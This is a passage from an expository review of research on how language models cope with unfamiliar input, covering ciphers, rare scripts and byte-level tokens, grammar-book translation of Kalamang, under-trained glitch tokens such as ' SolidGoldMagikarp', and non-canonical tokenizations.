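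An invented code based on tokens would avoid the problems with letters and token boundaries. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) describes one that always replaces each token with the same other token, so that "school" might become "apple" throughout. Every token stays familiar, and because the substitution is one-to-one, enough examples could in principle reveal it. Testing base models on such a code and on an equally simple one that is common online would show much more clearly how far the skill depends on exposure.

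### Unknown ciphers and the models of 2026

Undoing a cipher is much harder when the prompt doesn't reveal the method or the language. *Rashid* (2026) tested a model on texts in several languages after replacing each letter with another according to a secret table. The model had to guess the language, work out the cipher, decode the text and translate it. It consistently guessed English when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, though it often recognised Polish. It also tended to translate the word meanings supplied in the prompt into the language it had guessed, without deciphering anything.

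The nearest-task view and the common-text view would both predict a bias towards English. The failure is weaker evidence against the simplicity view, because a secret table for an unnamed language is far from simple. There are $26!$, or about $4\times10^{26}$, ways to rearrange a 26-letter alphabet, but only 25 ways to shift it.

*Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) obtained similar results with newer models. It tests whether models can infer a language's grammatical features from sample sentences. Given unaltered sentences from 127 languages, Google's Gemma 4 named the language 64% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 58%. After the researchers applied a cipher, the rate fell to zero for Gemma 4 and at most 0.8% for Qwen3.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna still named 3% to 4% of the enciphered languages, all of them well-known European ones.

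The models could still learn something from the enciphered sentences. Increasing the number of sentences with English translations from 16 to 128 raised accuracy on the grammar questions by 2.8 points for Gemma 4 and 2.3 for Qwen3.6. With 128 pairs, shuffling the translations so that they no longer matched the sentences lowered accuracy by 5.3 points for Gemma 4 and 6.1 for Qwen3.6. The models were therefore using the correspondence between the two languages, even though they almost never identified the text.

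## Rare scripts, altered spellings and languages taught in the prompt

Most ciphers replace familiar letters with other familiar letters. A rare script is stranger, because the tokenizer may have no tokens for its letters, in which case it encodes them as individual bytes.

### Falling back on bytes

Unicode, the standard list of the world's characters, gives each character a number, and the UTF-8 encoding turns that number into one to four bytes. An English letter takes one byte, and a Cyrillic or Hebrew letter takes two. A tokenizer with a token for each of the 256 possible bytes can therefore represent any text, even in a script its developers never considered.

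Mormon settlers in Utah devised the Deseret alphabet for English in the nineteenth century. Its letter 𐐔, for the sound of D, has the hexadecimal number 10414, which takes four bytes:

$$000\;010000\;010000\;010100\;\longrightarrow\;\underbrace{11110\,000}_{\text{F0}}\;\underbrace{10\,010000}_{\text{90}}\;\underbrace{10\,010000}_{\text{90}}\;\underbrace{10\,010100}_{\text{94}}$$

In UTF-8, a first byte beginning with the bits 11110 marks a four-byte character, and each later byte begins with 10. A three-letter word in Deseret therefore takes 12 bytes and up to 12 tokens, while "dog" is usually a single token. Most of those bytes carry little information, because the first two bytes of every Deseret letter are F0 90 and the third is either 90 or 91. The model has to identify the word mostly from the last byte of each letter, in sequences that were rare in its training text.

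Models also have difficulty writing in rare scripts. After the bytes F0 AB, for instance, the next byte must begin with the bits 10. According to *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), a model can start a new character there instead, and its output may then become increasingly incoherent. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) proves that any vocabulary containing pieces of characters makes such errors possible, so avoiding them depends on the model's probabilities. According to *Beyond Perplexity*, learning the rule depends on exposure to varied byte patterns, even though it is short and holds for every character. A model that reliably extended simple rules would carry it over from common characters to rare ones.

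### Links between scripts inside a model

A model might handle a less common script by connecting it to a more familiar one. Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *RomanLens*, found signs of this with the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its intermediate layers to see which tokens they favour. When Llama-2 7B, a base model from Meta, translated the French word for "door" into Hindi, pieces of the Hindi word "darwaza" appeared in Latin letters in layers 20 to 29, and Hindi script replaced them in the final layers.

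They call this latent romanization, and they found it in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese. It happens only occasionally. In the main measurements, on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model from Google, they counted it only when a Latin-letter token reached a probability of 0.1 in an intermediate layer. For most languages, this happened in at most 1% of cases at the start of a word and at most 20% at the end.

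The researchers also took the model's internal state for one word, such as "elephant", and inserted it while the model was translating a different word into Italian. The results were almost the same whether the original word was in its native script or in Latin letters, with a KL divergence between them below 0.01. This suggests that both spellings lead to the same internal concept.

But shared concepts for simple nouns don't guarantee shared knowledge. *CyrillicQA* (2026) cites a study by Ifergan and colleagues, who found that differences in alphabet in particular separate what a model knows in one language from what it knows in another. People also often write languages such as Hindi in Latin letters online, so a model could learn the connection between the two scripts from its training text. Saji and colleagues add that their method works poorly when the tokenizer splits characters into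 bytes, as it does with the rarest scripts.

### What models recover from odd byte sequences

Erziev (2025), in *À la recherche du sens perdu*, tested whether models could read English encoded as unfamiliar bytes. Each encoding adds a fixed multiple of 256 to the Unicode number of every letter. One encoding turns "a" into a Byzantine musical symbol with the bytes F0 9D 81 A1. Only the last byte changes from letter to letter, running in order from A1 for "a" to BA for "z".

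The encoded message was always "say abracadabra". Erziev sent it once alone and once after the plain English word "decipher", and counted a reply as a success if it contained a word within three single-letter edits of "abracadabra". All the models were instruction-tuned.

| Model | Encodings tested | Read without a hint | Read after "decipher" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,342 | 301 (6.9%) | 1,299 (29.9%) |
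| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 4,342 | 177 (4.1%) | 277 (6.4%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 4,342 | 93 (2.1%) | 144 (3.3%) |
| GPT-4o | 1,416 | 14 (1.0%) | 13 (0.9%) |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 4,342 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o could read English encoded in Byzantine musical notation. People have probably written little English that way, so its success is hard to attribute to training on the same code. But all 4,342 encodings use the same rule, each with a different constant, and a model that had learned the rule should have read nearly all of them. Instead, as with the shift ciphers, success depended heavily on the constant.

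Success also depended on the model. Without the hint, the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only 58 successes in common, and each read many encodings that the other did not. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about four, so some encodings are easier than others. Some of the difference between the versions may be luck, because Erziev sent each prompt only once and most models choose their words partly at random.

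Erziev suggests that a model may ignore the repeated leading bytes as filler and treat the rest as a substitution cipher, but calls this pure speculation. Another test fits this idea, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet read only 0.9% of the two-byte and three-byte encodings when the bits that identify the letter came at the start of each character instead of the end.

### Linguistics puzzles with new spellings

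Changing the spelling of a real language can show how much a model relies on remembered words. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives words or phrases in a language, often an obscure one, with their translations. The solver must work out the rules and apply them to new examples.

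The researchers removed the name of the language and swapped its letters, using a separate set of permitted swaps for each problem. Random swaps could have destroyed the language's rules. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is "-siz" after e or i and "-suz" after o or u, so they could exchange one pair of vowels for another but not split a pair. They made up to six new versions of each problem, and two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad confirmed that a sample could still be solved by the same steps.

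The best score fell from about 0.59 on the original problems to 0.48 on the altered ones, where GPT-5 scored highest. All the models were instruction-tuned or trained to reason.

Much of the drop seems to reflect knowledge of particular languages. Scores fell by 0.59 on the Japanese and Finnish problems and by 0.57 on the Italian one. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still scored 0.08 on the originals, where it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh, for example, but only 0.02 on the altered versions. Memorized answers can't explain the whole drop, because scores also fell on five problems from 2025 that weren't yet online.

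But part of the drop reflects the general difficulty of working with strange spelling. In a trial with 172 people on six easier problems, those who received an altered version scored 5.7 points lower. On the same problems, models lost 8.6 points on average and reasoning models lost 5.8, about as much as the people. The overall drop of 11 points therefore shouldn't all be treated as lost knowledge, but subtracting the human loss from it would be wrong because the six problems were unusually easy.

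Tokenization may also contribute. To test this, Khouja and colleagues gave Aya 23, a multilingual model, the foreign words split into single characters or with dashes between the letters.

| Spelling | Normal tokens | Dashes between letters | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.053 |
| Altered | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.035 |

They conclude that tokenization alone doesn't explain the drop, because neither change raised the scores. However, the gap between original and altered spellings shrank from 0.037 to 0.006 with dashes and to 0.018 with single characters, so familiar tokens may be part of what makes the original spelling easier. The scores are too close to zero for the test to settle the question.

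Memorization can still help a model read the altered spelling, because the grammar stays the same. *Think Fast* (2026), which tests newer models on the benchmark, therefore overstates the effect when it describes the altered spelling as removing any benefit from memorization. A model that has learned about Turkish vowels could recognise their pattern in new letters, and the researchers deliberately kept names and recognisable loanwords. A score of 0.48 still requires a lot of inference from the examples, since the altered words almost certainly appeared in no training text.

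### Learning a language from a grammar book

A prompt can also contain a description of a whole language. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) introduced this test using Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no presence on the web. The materials included a linguist's grammar, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 sentences with English translations. Models translated far better with these materials than without them, but not as well as a person who had learned from them.

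Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, asked which part of the book helped. They separated its example sentences and word pairs from its explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, an instruction-tuned Google model. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely a translation matches a reference translation in its short sequences of letters and words.

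| Material in the prompt | Length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A few similar examples for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but account for nearly all of its benefit. When translating into Kalamang, the model scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples alone, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary. Across all their prompts, the score closely followed the share of words in the test sentences that also appeared in the prompt. The book's explanations also contain some Kalamang words, which could be why they helped. The test set had only 100 sentences, so the study could have missed a small benefit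 from the grammar itself.

A grammar book did not help Gemini translate into languages it had already learned something about. Its score for English to Nepali was 42.5 without the book and 42.6 with it. For English to Guarani, adding the book lowered the score from 26.6 to 22.2.

*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) also found that translated sentences help more than a grammar. Aycock and colleagues suggest that the problem may be how the grammar presents its information, and they have some evidence for this. When Gemini had to distinguish real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones, it did best overall with the examples plus a list of grammatical features from a standardised database. The list was nearly as long as the book's explanations, so its format probably mattered more than its length.

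### Translating with rules alone

Newer models can translate from rules without any example sentences. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) tested models on generated pairs of artificial languages with invented words. The prompt contained a formal grammar that listed every word with its translation and gave rules for building the same sentence in both languages. A translation counted only if it was exactly right.

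GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammar grew towards several thousand rules, roughly as many as a human language would need. These results conflict with the claim that models can't use grammatical descriptions, but the two tests are quite different. A linguist's prose is much more open to interpretation than a formal list of rules, and GPT-5 is much stronger than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

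Changing the word order of the target language made almost no difference, even when the object came first and the subject last, which is the basic order in fewer than 1% of the world's languages. This order should have caused more errors if GPT-5 had been treating each invented language as the nearest familiar one, so the result is good evidence for rule extension.

The script made a large difference, even though the grammars were otherwise equivalent. GPT-5 did best when the target language used Latin letters, worse with Cyrillic and worse still with Hebrew. When the Hebrew included the dots and dashes that mark vowels, it scored zero at every sentence length and grammar size. Petty and colleagues suggest that models tend to produce token sequences like those in their training text, even when the prompt contains the correct words. The result fits the common-text view and could also fit the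 nearest-task view. A preference for simple rules doesn't explain it, because changing the alphabet barely changes the complexity of the rules.

The complete failure with marked Hebrew may result from how the translations were scored. Unicode often allows several ways to store a letter with its marks, so a translation that looks right on the screen could fail an exact comparison. This would not explain the lower scores for Cyrillic and unmarked Hebrew.

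Token length is a more general confound. Suppose a model writes each token correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. It would get 67% of 40-token sentences exactly right and 20% of 160-token sentences ($0.99^{40}\approx0.67$ and $0.99^{160}\approx0.20$). A script that splits into four times as many tokens would therefore lower the score considerably, even if the model applied every rule equally well. Comparing scripts at equal token counts would show how much of the effect remains.

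Exposure to related languages is harder to control with real languages than with invented ones. A model trained on no Kalamang text may still have been trained on neighbouring languages or others with similar grammar. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) partly addresses this by testing separately on languages that are related to those in its translation training and languages that are not. This split accounts only for the additional training, and the base model's training data may already include text in any of these languages.

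## Tokens that never appeared in training

When a tokenizer has no token for a rare letter, it splits the letter into bytes, which the model has seen in other text. But a tokenizer can also have a single token for a string that never appeared in the training text, in which case the model has learned nothing about that token.

### From a username to a token

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single bytes as tokens and finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a collection of text. It adds the joined pair to the vocabulary and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. A string that is common in that collection becomes a token even if it is missing from the model's training text.

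The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. (The leading space is part of the token.) It is in the 50,257-token vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share, where tokens are numbered roughly in the order the procedure created them. "GoldMagikarp" is number 42,202 and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is number 43,453, so the procedure built the name late and in steps. For another username, " TheNitromeFan", the last two steps have consecutive numbers: " TheNitrome" is 42,089 and the full name is 42,090. The tokenizer probably almost never uses the shorter token, because "Fan" nearly always follows it in text and the tokenizer then uses the longer one.

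*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) suggests that the text used to build the tokenizer included Reddit threads, logs from online games and the internal pages of web shops, and that the model's more carefully selected training text left many of these out.

A single document can be enough to create a token. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several odd tokens in StarCoder2, a family of open models for code, to their origins. Several long tokens came from one file that repeated dummy Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. Another token, "Ostschwizertütsch", which relates to Swiss German, came from a list of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect.

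### What GPT-3 and ChatGPT did with these tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins noticed the tokens while studying how GPT models represent their vocabulary, then asked two instruction-tuned models to repeat them. ChatGPT returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for " TheNitromeFan". Replies from davinci-instruct-beta, an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, included claims that it couldn't hear the user, insults and "You are a banana".

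Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins set davinci-instruct-beta to choose the most probable token every time, but it still gave different replies to the same prompt. They guess that several continuations had almost equal probabilities, so rounding errors determined which one the model produced.

To find more such tokens, they asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, then gave ChatGPT the few thousand that looked suspicious. ChatGPT failed to repeat 374 of them. About 241 of these were mostly fragments of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". The other 133 or so either made ChatGPT stall or produce something unrelated, or led to the strangest replies from davinci-instruct-beta.

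Insults and excuses from instruction-tuned models are poor evidence about next-token prediction. ChatGPT stopped responding this way within days of the report, apparently because OpenAI had fixed the problem. The weights of base models show how the problem arises.

### What training does to an unseen token

A model stores a list of numbers, or vector, for every token it can read. When token $v$ appears in the prompt, the model looks up its input vector $e_v$ and passes it to the first layer. If $v$ never appears in the training text, the loss never depends on $e_v$, so gradient updates from the loss leave it unchanged.

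Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, an unseen input vector after $t$ steps is

$$e_v^{(t)}=(1-\eta\lambda)^t\,e_v^{(0)}\approx e^{-\eta\lambda t}\,e_v^{(0)}.$$

If $\eta\lambda$ is $3\times10^{-5}$ (an invented value), 100,000 steps reduce the vector to about 5% of its original length. Without weight decay, the vector keeps its random starting value.

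Most models have a second set of vectors for writing tokens. The score of token $v$ is $u_v\cdot h$, where $u_v$ is its output vector and $h$ is the model's final representation of the text so far. If the model gives $v$ a probability of $q_v$, the gradient of the log-loss for one prediction is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_v}=(q_v-y_v)\,h,$$

where $y_v$ is 1 if $v$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For an unseen token, $y_v$ is always 0, so every step subtracts a multiple of $h$ from $u_v$. The same thing happens to every other unseen token, which is why Land and Bartolo expect all their output vectors to move in a common direction, away from the model's average final representation.

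The loss trains the model never to output an unseen token, but not how to respond when one appears in the prompt. If the model has separate input and output vectors, this training doesn't change the unseen token's input vector. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for input and output, so training it not to output an unseen token also changes how it processes that token in a prompt.

GPT-J, an open base model with GPT-2's vocabulary, has separate input and output vectors. Many of its unseen tokens have input vectors about 0.06 from the average of all the token vectors, which has a length of about 1.72. This doesn't quite fit the account above, which predicts input vectors close to zero or scattered at random. A constant that the model adds to every input vector could explain this pattern. Rumbelow and Watkins report the clustering but say they have no good explanation for it.

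### Finding under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo used these effects to find under-trained tokens automatically. For models with separate input vectors, they looked for the shortest ones. For models with a single set, they started from a group $R$ of tokens that were almost certainly unused, such as placeholders, and measured how far each token's output vector points away from the group's average:

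$$u_{\text{ref}}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}u_r,\qquad d(v)=1-\frac{u_v\cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\|u_v\|\,\|u_{\text{ref}}\|}.$$

A distance near zero suggests the token is also unused. In OLMo, an open model whose training text is public, both measures closely tracked how often each token occurred in that text.

They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with three prompts designed for base models. One describes a device that repeats its input exactly, gives 19 identical examples with the token, and leaves the next output blank. A normal token should be almost certain to come next. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% in all three prompts. This confirmed 175 tokens in OLMo, and testing nearly all of its vocabulary confirmed 191, so the 2% cutoff missed few of them.

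The confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The table shows some of the results for base models, with percentages calculated from the counts.

| Model | Source of its tokenizer | Confirmed / tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 / 999 | 0.20% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own, built from the model's training data | 10 / 993 | 0.02% |
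| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 / 993 | 0.35% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's GPT-4 tokenizer, extended | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.62% |

The most useful comparison is between GPT-NeoX and OLMo, which share a tokenizer but were trained on different text. OLMo has almost 18 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. This supports the idea that such tokens come from a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, whose training text was probably closer to the tokenizer's.

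Factors other than the mismatch also affect these counts. Google's Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B have the same vocabulary, but Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 tokens in the 2B model and 800 in the 7B model.

The test also can't show whether a model has trouble reading a token or only writing it. AI21's Jamba model has a token that marks the start of a text. The model's weights show clearly that it saw this token in training, but in the test it never gave the token a probability above about $10^{-8}$, presumably because it had only ever had to read it. Failure to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" could therefore come from an uninformative input vector, a suppressed output vector or both.

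### Vectors that match no token

Asking for a definition avoids part of this problem, because the model doesn't have to write the token. In *Mapping the semantic void* (2023), Matthew Watkins inserted vectors that belong to no token into the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is" and had GPT-J complete it.

GPT-J defined the average of all the token vectors as "a person who is not a member of a group". Watkins then tried 100 random vectors at each of 112 distances from the average. Most real tokens lie at a distance of about 1, but random vectors at that distance still produced mainly definitions about group membership. Between about 2 and 200, definitions of small, round or pointed things became common. Beyond 500, definitions about group membership dominated again.

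He also moved the vectors of real words. As he shifted " hatred" further from its original position, the definition stayed accurate at first ("a strong feeling of dislike or hostility") and then became circular ("a feeling of hatred"). Eventually it became "a person who is not a member of a particular group". Shifts in random directions had a similar effect.

In the most informative test, a control with nothing between the quotation marks, GPT-J defined the empty string as "a person who is a member of a group". Watkins reports that someone with access to base GPT-4 got the same answer. So GPT-J apparently treats many of the invented vectors as if the word were missing and writes a generic definition.

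That generic definition depends on the rest of the prompt. When Watkins began the prompt with "According to the dictionary" instead, vectors close to the average produced "'to be' or 'to become'" about 90% of the time. This supports the version of the common-text view in which a model's fallback depends on which text is common given the parts of the prompt it still recognises, not just on how common text is overall.

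Some of the definitions were oddly specific. GPT-3 defined one garbled string of accented letters as a member of the Mormon church, but it may not have associated the string with Mormonism at all. As with GPT-4's quotation from Hamlet, a model can arrive at a specific phrase by producing one likely word after another. Here, "a person who is a member of the" could have led to "Church" and then to the rest of the definition.

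The general pattern seems repeatable. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024) extended the experiment to fifteen other open base models from four families and found many of the same outputs. The details deserve more caution. A commenter on a related post, *Phallocentricity in GPT-J's bizarre stratified ontology* (2024), objected that such experiments leave a lot of room to find eye-catching patterns. This is a real concern because Watkins sorted the definitions into themes after reading them.

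Readers also suggested that the model's internal rescaling explains why the definitions are so vague at very short and very long distances. GPT-J rescales each vector to a standard length before a layer uses it, so mainly the direction matters. A random offset of length $r$ is almost perpendicular to the average vector, so the cosine of the angle between the new vector and the average is about

$$\frac{1.72}{\sqrt{1.72^2+r^2}}.$$

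This is 0.96 for an offset of 0.5, so all vectors close to the average are very similar inputs to the model. It falls to 0.02 for an offset of 100 and 0.003 for 500. The directions are almost equally random at those two distances, yet the definitions were much less varied at 500, so rescaling the input can't be the whole explanation.

Real under-trained tokens can produce the same kind of output as the invented vectors. Watkins gave the definition prompt to the base version of GPT-3 and to davinci-instruct-beta. One of the definitions he lists for " SolidGoldMagikarp" is "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture".

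### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer vocabularies still contain such tokens. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights. Their tokenizer has 201,088 tokens and extends the one used for GPT-4o, according to the model card. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) found about 936 tokens with unusually short input vectors, or 0.5% of the vocabulary, and inferred that they probably never occurred in training. A reader cautioned that several factors affect vector length, and that the inference depends on how OpenAI applied weight decay.

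When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat "ауааԥсыра", it replied with a Malayalam word for "people". The string appears to be Abkhaz for "population". If so, the model had learned roughly what the token means but couldn't reproduce it, which would make the token rare in training rather than unseen.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in ten chat models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, and classified 12% to 20% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens. These figures aren't comparable with Land and Bartolo's 0.1% to 1%, because Tang and colleagues counted a token if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and a model can fail at spelling or counting even with tokens that were common in training. The 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 have the same vocabulary, but the smaller had 22,026 glitch tokens and the larger had 15,878.

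They then replaced each glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same text, choosing the sequence by trial. This fixed 85% of the failures on average. Some of that improvement may come only from letters being easier to count in shorter pieces. But accuracy on questions about things named by these tokens also rose, from 44% to 69%, and the models' loss on the next 32 tokens of text fell by 3.8%. For many glitch tokens, then, the model had learned information about the string but couldn't use it when given the single token.

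Ordinary tokens can also produce strange replies. Tang and colleagues cite Hruss (2026), who found in *Opus 5 Glitch Text* that Claude Opus 5 gives bizarre answers to the words "see the below" followed by a dash. Hruss suspects that the model fills in the missing text as a base model would.

### Fallback, nearest token or leftover numbers

The generic definitions are good evidence that the model falls back on common text, but "distribute" and "182" are not generic replies to a request to repeat something.

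In GPT-J, an unseen token's nearest neighbours are other unseen tokens, because their embeddings cluster around the average embedding and most ordinary tokens lie about equally far from it. This counts against the idea that the model treats an unseen token as the nearest token it knows. The clustering may also explain why davinci-instruct-beta sometimes repeated one glitch token as another, such as "EStreamFrame" as "SpaceEngineers". Replies such as "Dragons" for " Skydragon" suggest that the model had learned a little about some of the tokens.

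Replies with no visible connection to the token are more likely to be artefacts of whatever numbers were left in its vector. ChatGPT at first consistently repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers", but a couple of weeks later, during a period of frequent updates, it consistently wrote "406". An artefact could easily change in this way. Training the same base model from several random seeds would be a better test, because an artefact should change with the seed, while a fallback to common text should not.

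Training on other strings can change a network's response to an unseen string such as "abaa", but it does not improve the input vector of an unseen token, at least in models with separate input and output vectors. The input vectors form a lookup table with one row per token, and the loss updates a row only when its token appears in the input. The later layers still determine what the model does with an unused vector, but they have no information about which string it stands for.

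This also makes unseen tokens a poor guide to how models handle other kinds of novelty. A person who reads " SolidGoldMagikarp" for the first time can see that it contains "Solid" and "Gold", but the model receives only one uninformative vector. It could not recover the spelling from that vector by preferring simple rules or by drawing on similar tasks. A message in a home-made cipher, by contrast, usually reaches the model as tokens with well-trained vectors, and the prompt may contain everything needed to find the pattern.

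## Familiar tokens in sequences that never occurred

A sequence can consist entirely of common tokens and still be one that the tokenizer never produces. For example, a tokenizer might turn " cat" into a single token, although its vocabulary also contains " c" and "at". Researchers call the tokenizer's output the canonical tokenization. A ten-letter word can be split in up to $2^9=512$ ways, depending on which pieces are in the vocabulary, and only one is canonical.

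A tokenizer that always splits a given text the same way never produces the other token sequences that spell it. Those sequences therefore have a probability of exactly zero under the training distribution, which is true of almost nothing a person could type. Researchers have to bypass the tokenizer to give them to a model. Unlike under-trained tokens, the tokens in these sequences have well-trained vectors, so only their combination is new.

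### Splits the tokenizer never makes

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three instruction-tuned models the questions from 20 benchmarks, tokenized in two unusual ways. One was a split chosen uniformly at random from all those finer than the canonical one. The other used a separate token for every character. The table shows each model's score as a percentage of its score with canonical tokens, averaged over the benchmarks.

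| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These percentages overstate what the weaker models kept, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. On a set of hard science questions with four options each, OLMo's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 32.4% with single-character tokens. It kept 42% of its original score but only 14% of its original lead over guessing. Qwen's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 83.8% on the same questions, so it kept 96% of its lead.

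Unusual splits sometimes improved accuracy. Splitting text into single characters raised Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters, and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. The largest gain was in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Grouping them from the right, as 8, 492, 079 and 913, raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%. Numbers written with commas are probably split into much the same groups, so this split may be more familiar to the model than the others.

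Models may be able to read such sequences partly because ordinary training rewards knowledge of spelling. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-2's tokenizer, which represents "dictionary" as one token and "dictionaries" as "diction" and "aries". The two words share no tokens, so a model needs to know how its tokens are spelled to connect them. Training never scores the model's response to an unusual split, but what the model learned about spelling from canonically tokenized text carries over, so the response is far from arbitrary.

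The ability is weaker in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested instruction-tuned models in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost 24% of its score on average, about twice the loss that Zheng and colleagues found in English, though on different benchmarks. Qwen3-8B lost 11% and Gemma-3-12B lost 10%. Scores generally fell less in English and other languages common in training text than in languages such as Basque and Hungarian, which suggests that exposure matters. Most of the gap remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits with nearly the same number of tokens as the canonical one, so longer inputs don't explain most of the loss.

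### Why base models continue in garbled text

The models in both studies were instruction-tuned. When Zheng and colleagues gave the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 instructions in single-character tokens, the output was mostly nonsense. At most 32% of its words were among the 10,000 most common English words. When someone who liked to host guests asked for a recipe, one base model began its answer "I aam glade tio hear". The garbled reply goes on to mention guests and the home, so part of the request had influenced it.

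Two further tests separated reading from writing. In one, the models had to repeat a single word given in character tokens, correcting any typos. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. In the other, they had to identify the misspelled word in a pair, where one word contained a real error and the other was spelled correctly but given in character tokens. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

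Zheng and colleagues conclude that the base model and the instruction-tuned model both recognise the words but treat them as misspelled. The base model then continues the text in the same style, including the errors, while the instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the instruction looks like.

This behavior makes sense given the training text. A common word is normally encoded as one or two long tokens, but a typo splits it into shorter ones. Short fragments in the middle of English prose are therefore evidence of bad spelling, and a document full of typos usually continues with more of them. On this account, the base model treats the impossible prompt as the nearest familiar kind of document and predicts its continuation reasonably well, though the output is useless to someone who wanted an answer.

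To find out what instruction tuning changes, the researchers trained the base version of Llama-3.2-1B on pairs of instructions and responses, then varied the procedure. They scored each version by the share of common English words in its responses to instructions split into single-character tokens.

- Ordinary instruction tuning gave a score of 0.79.
- The model stayed fluent when the loss also covered the instruction, and when plain "Question" and "Answer" labels replaced the special markers between speakers.
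- Without any marker between instruction and response, the score fell to 0.07.
- When the researchers cut each response in two and presented the halves as instruction and response, it was 0.18, even with the markers in place.

The versions that failed had also trained on fluent, normally tokenized responses, so that training alone isn't enough. The model also has to learn that a boundary separates two texts and that the second need not resemble the first. In the version with halved responses, the text after the boundary always continued the text before it, so training favored keeping the same style.

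The claim about misspellings has less support than the claim about the boundary. If each of the 500 test words appeared once, a score of 55.8% is somewhat better than chance, so the instruction-tuned model may have had a slight ability to tell the difference. Some errors in the garbled output may also be real mistakes rather than imitations, because a base model that continues in single characters has to spell every word letter by letter, which it has rarely practised. Comparing this output with the same base model's response to a prompt with ordinary typos would help distinguish mistakes from imitations.

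In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that base models understand such prompts. They gave the base version of Llama-3.1-8B ten solved examples and a new question, then compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, so the model never had to write anything. The answers always had canonical tokens. Heavy random splitting of the new question lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 73.8% on school science questions and from 92.0% to 88.2% on questions about cause and effect. Accuracy fell more on word puzzles, such as finding the word that ends in a given letter, from 83.8% to 72.3%.

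When Steger and colleagues also split the questions in the ten examples, accuracy on the split puzzles rose to as much as 80.7%. Those examples show the model that strangely split questions have normally written answers, which is roughly what instruction tuning teaches. They might also lead a base model to write fluent answers, but the experiment measured only its choice among given options.

A base model's output is thus a poor measure of what it has understood.

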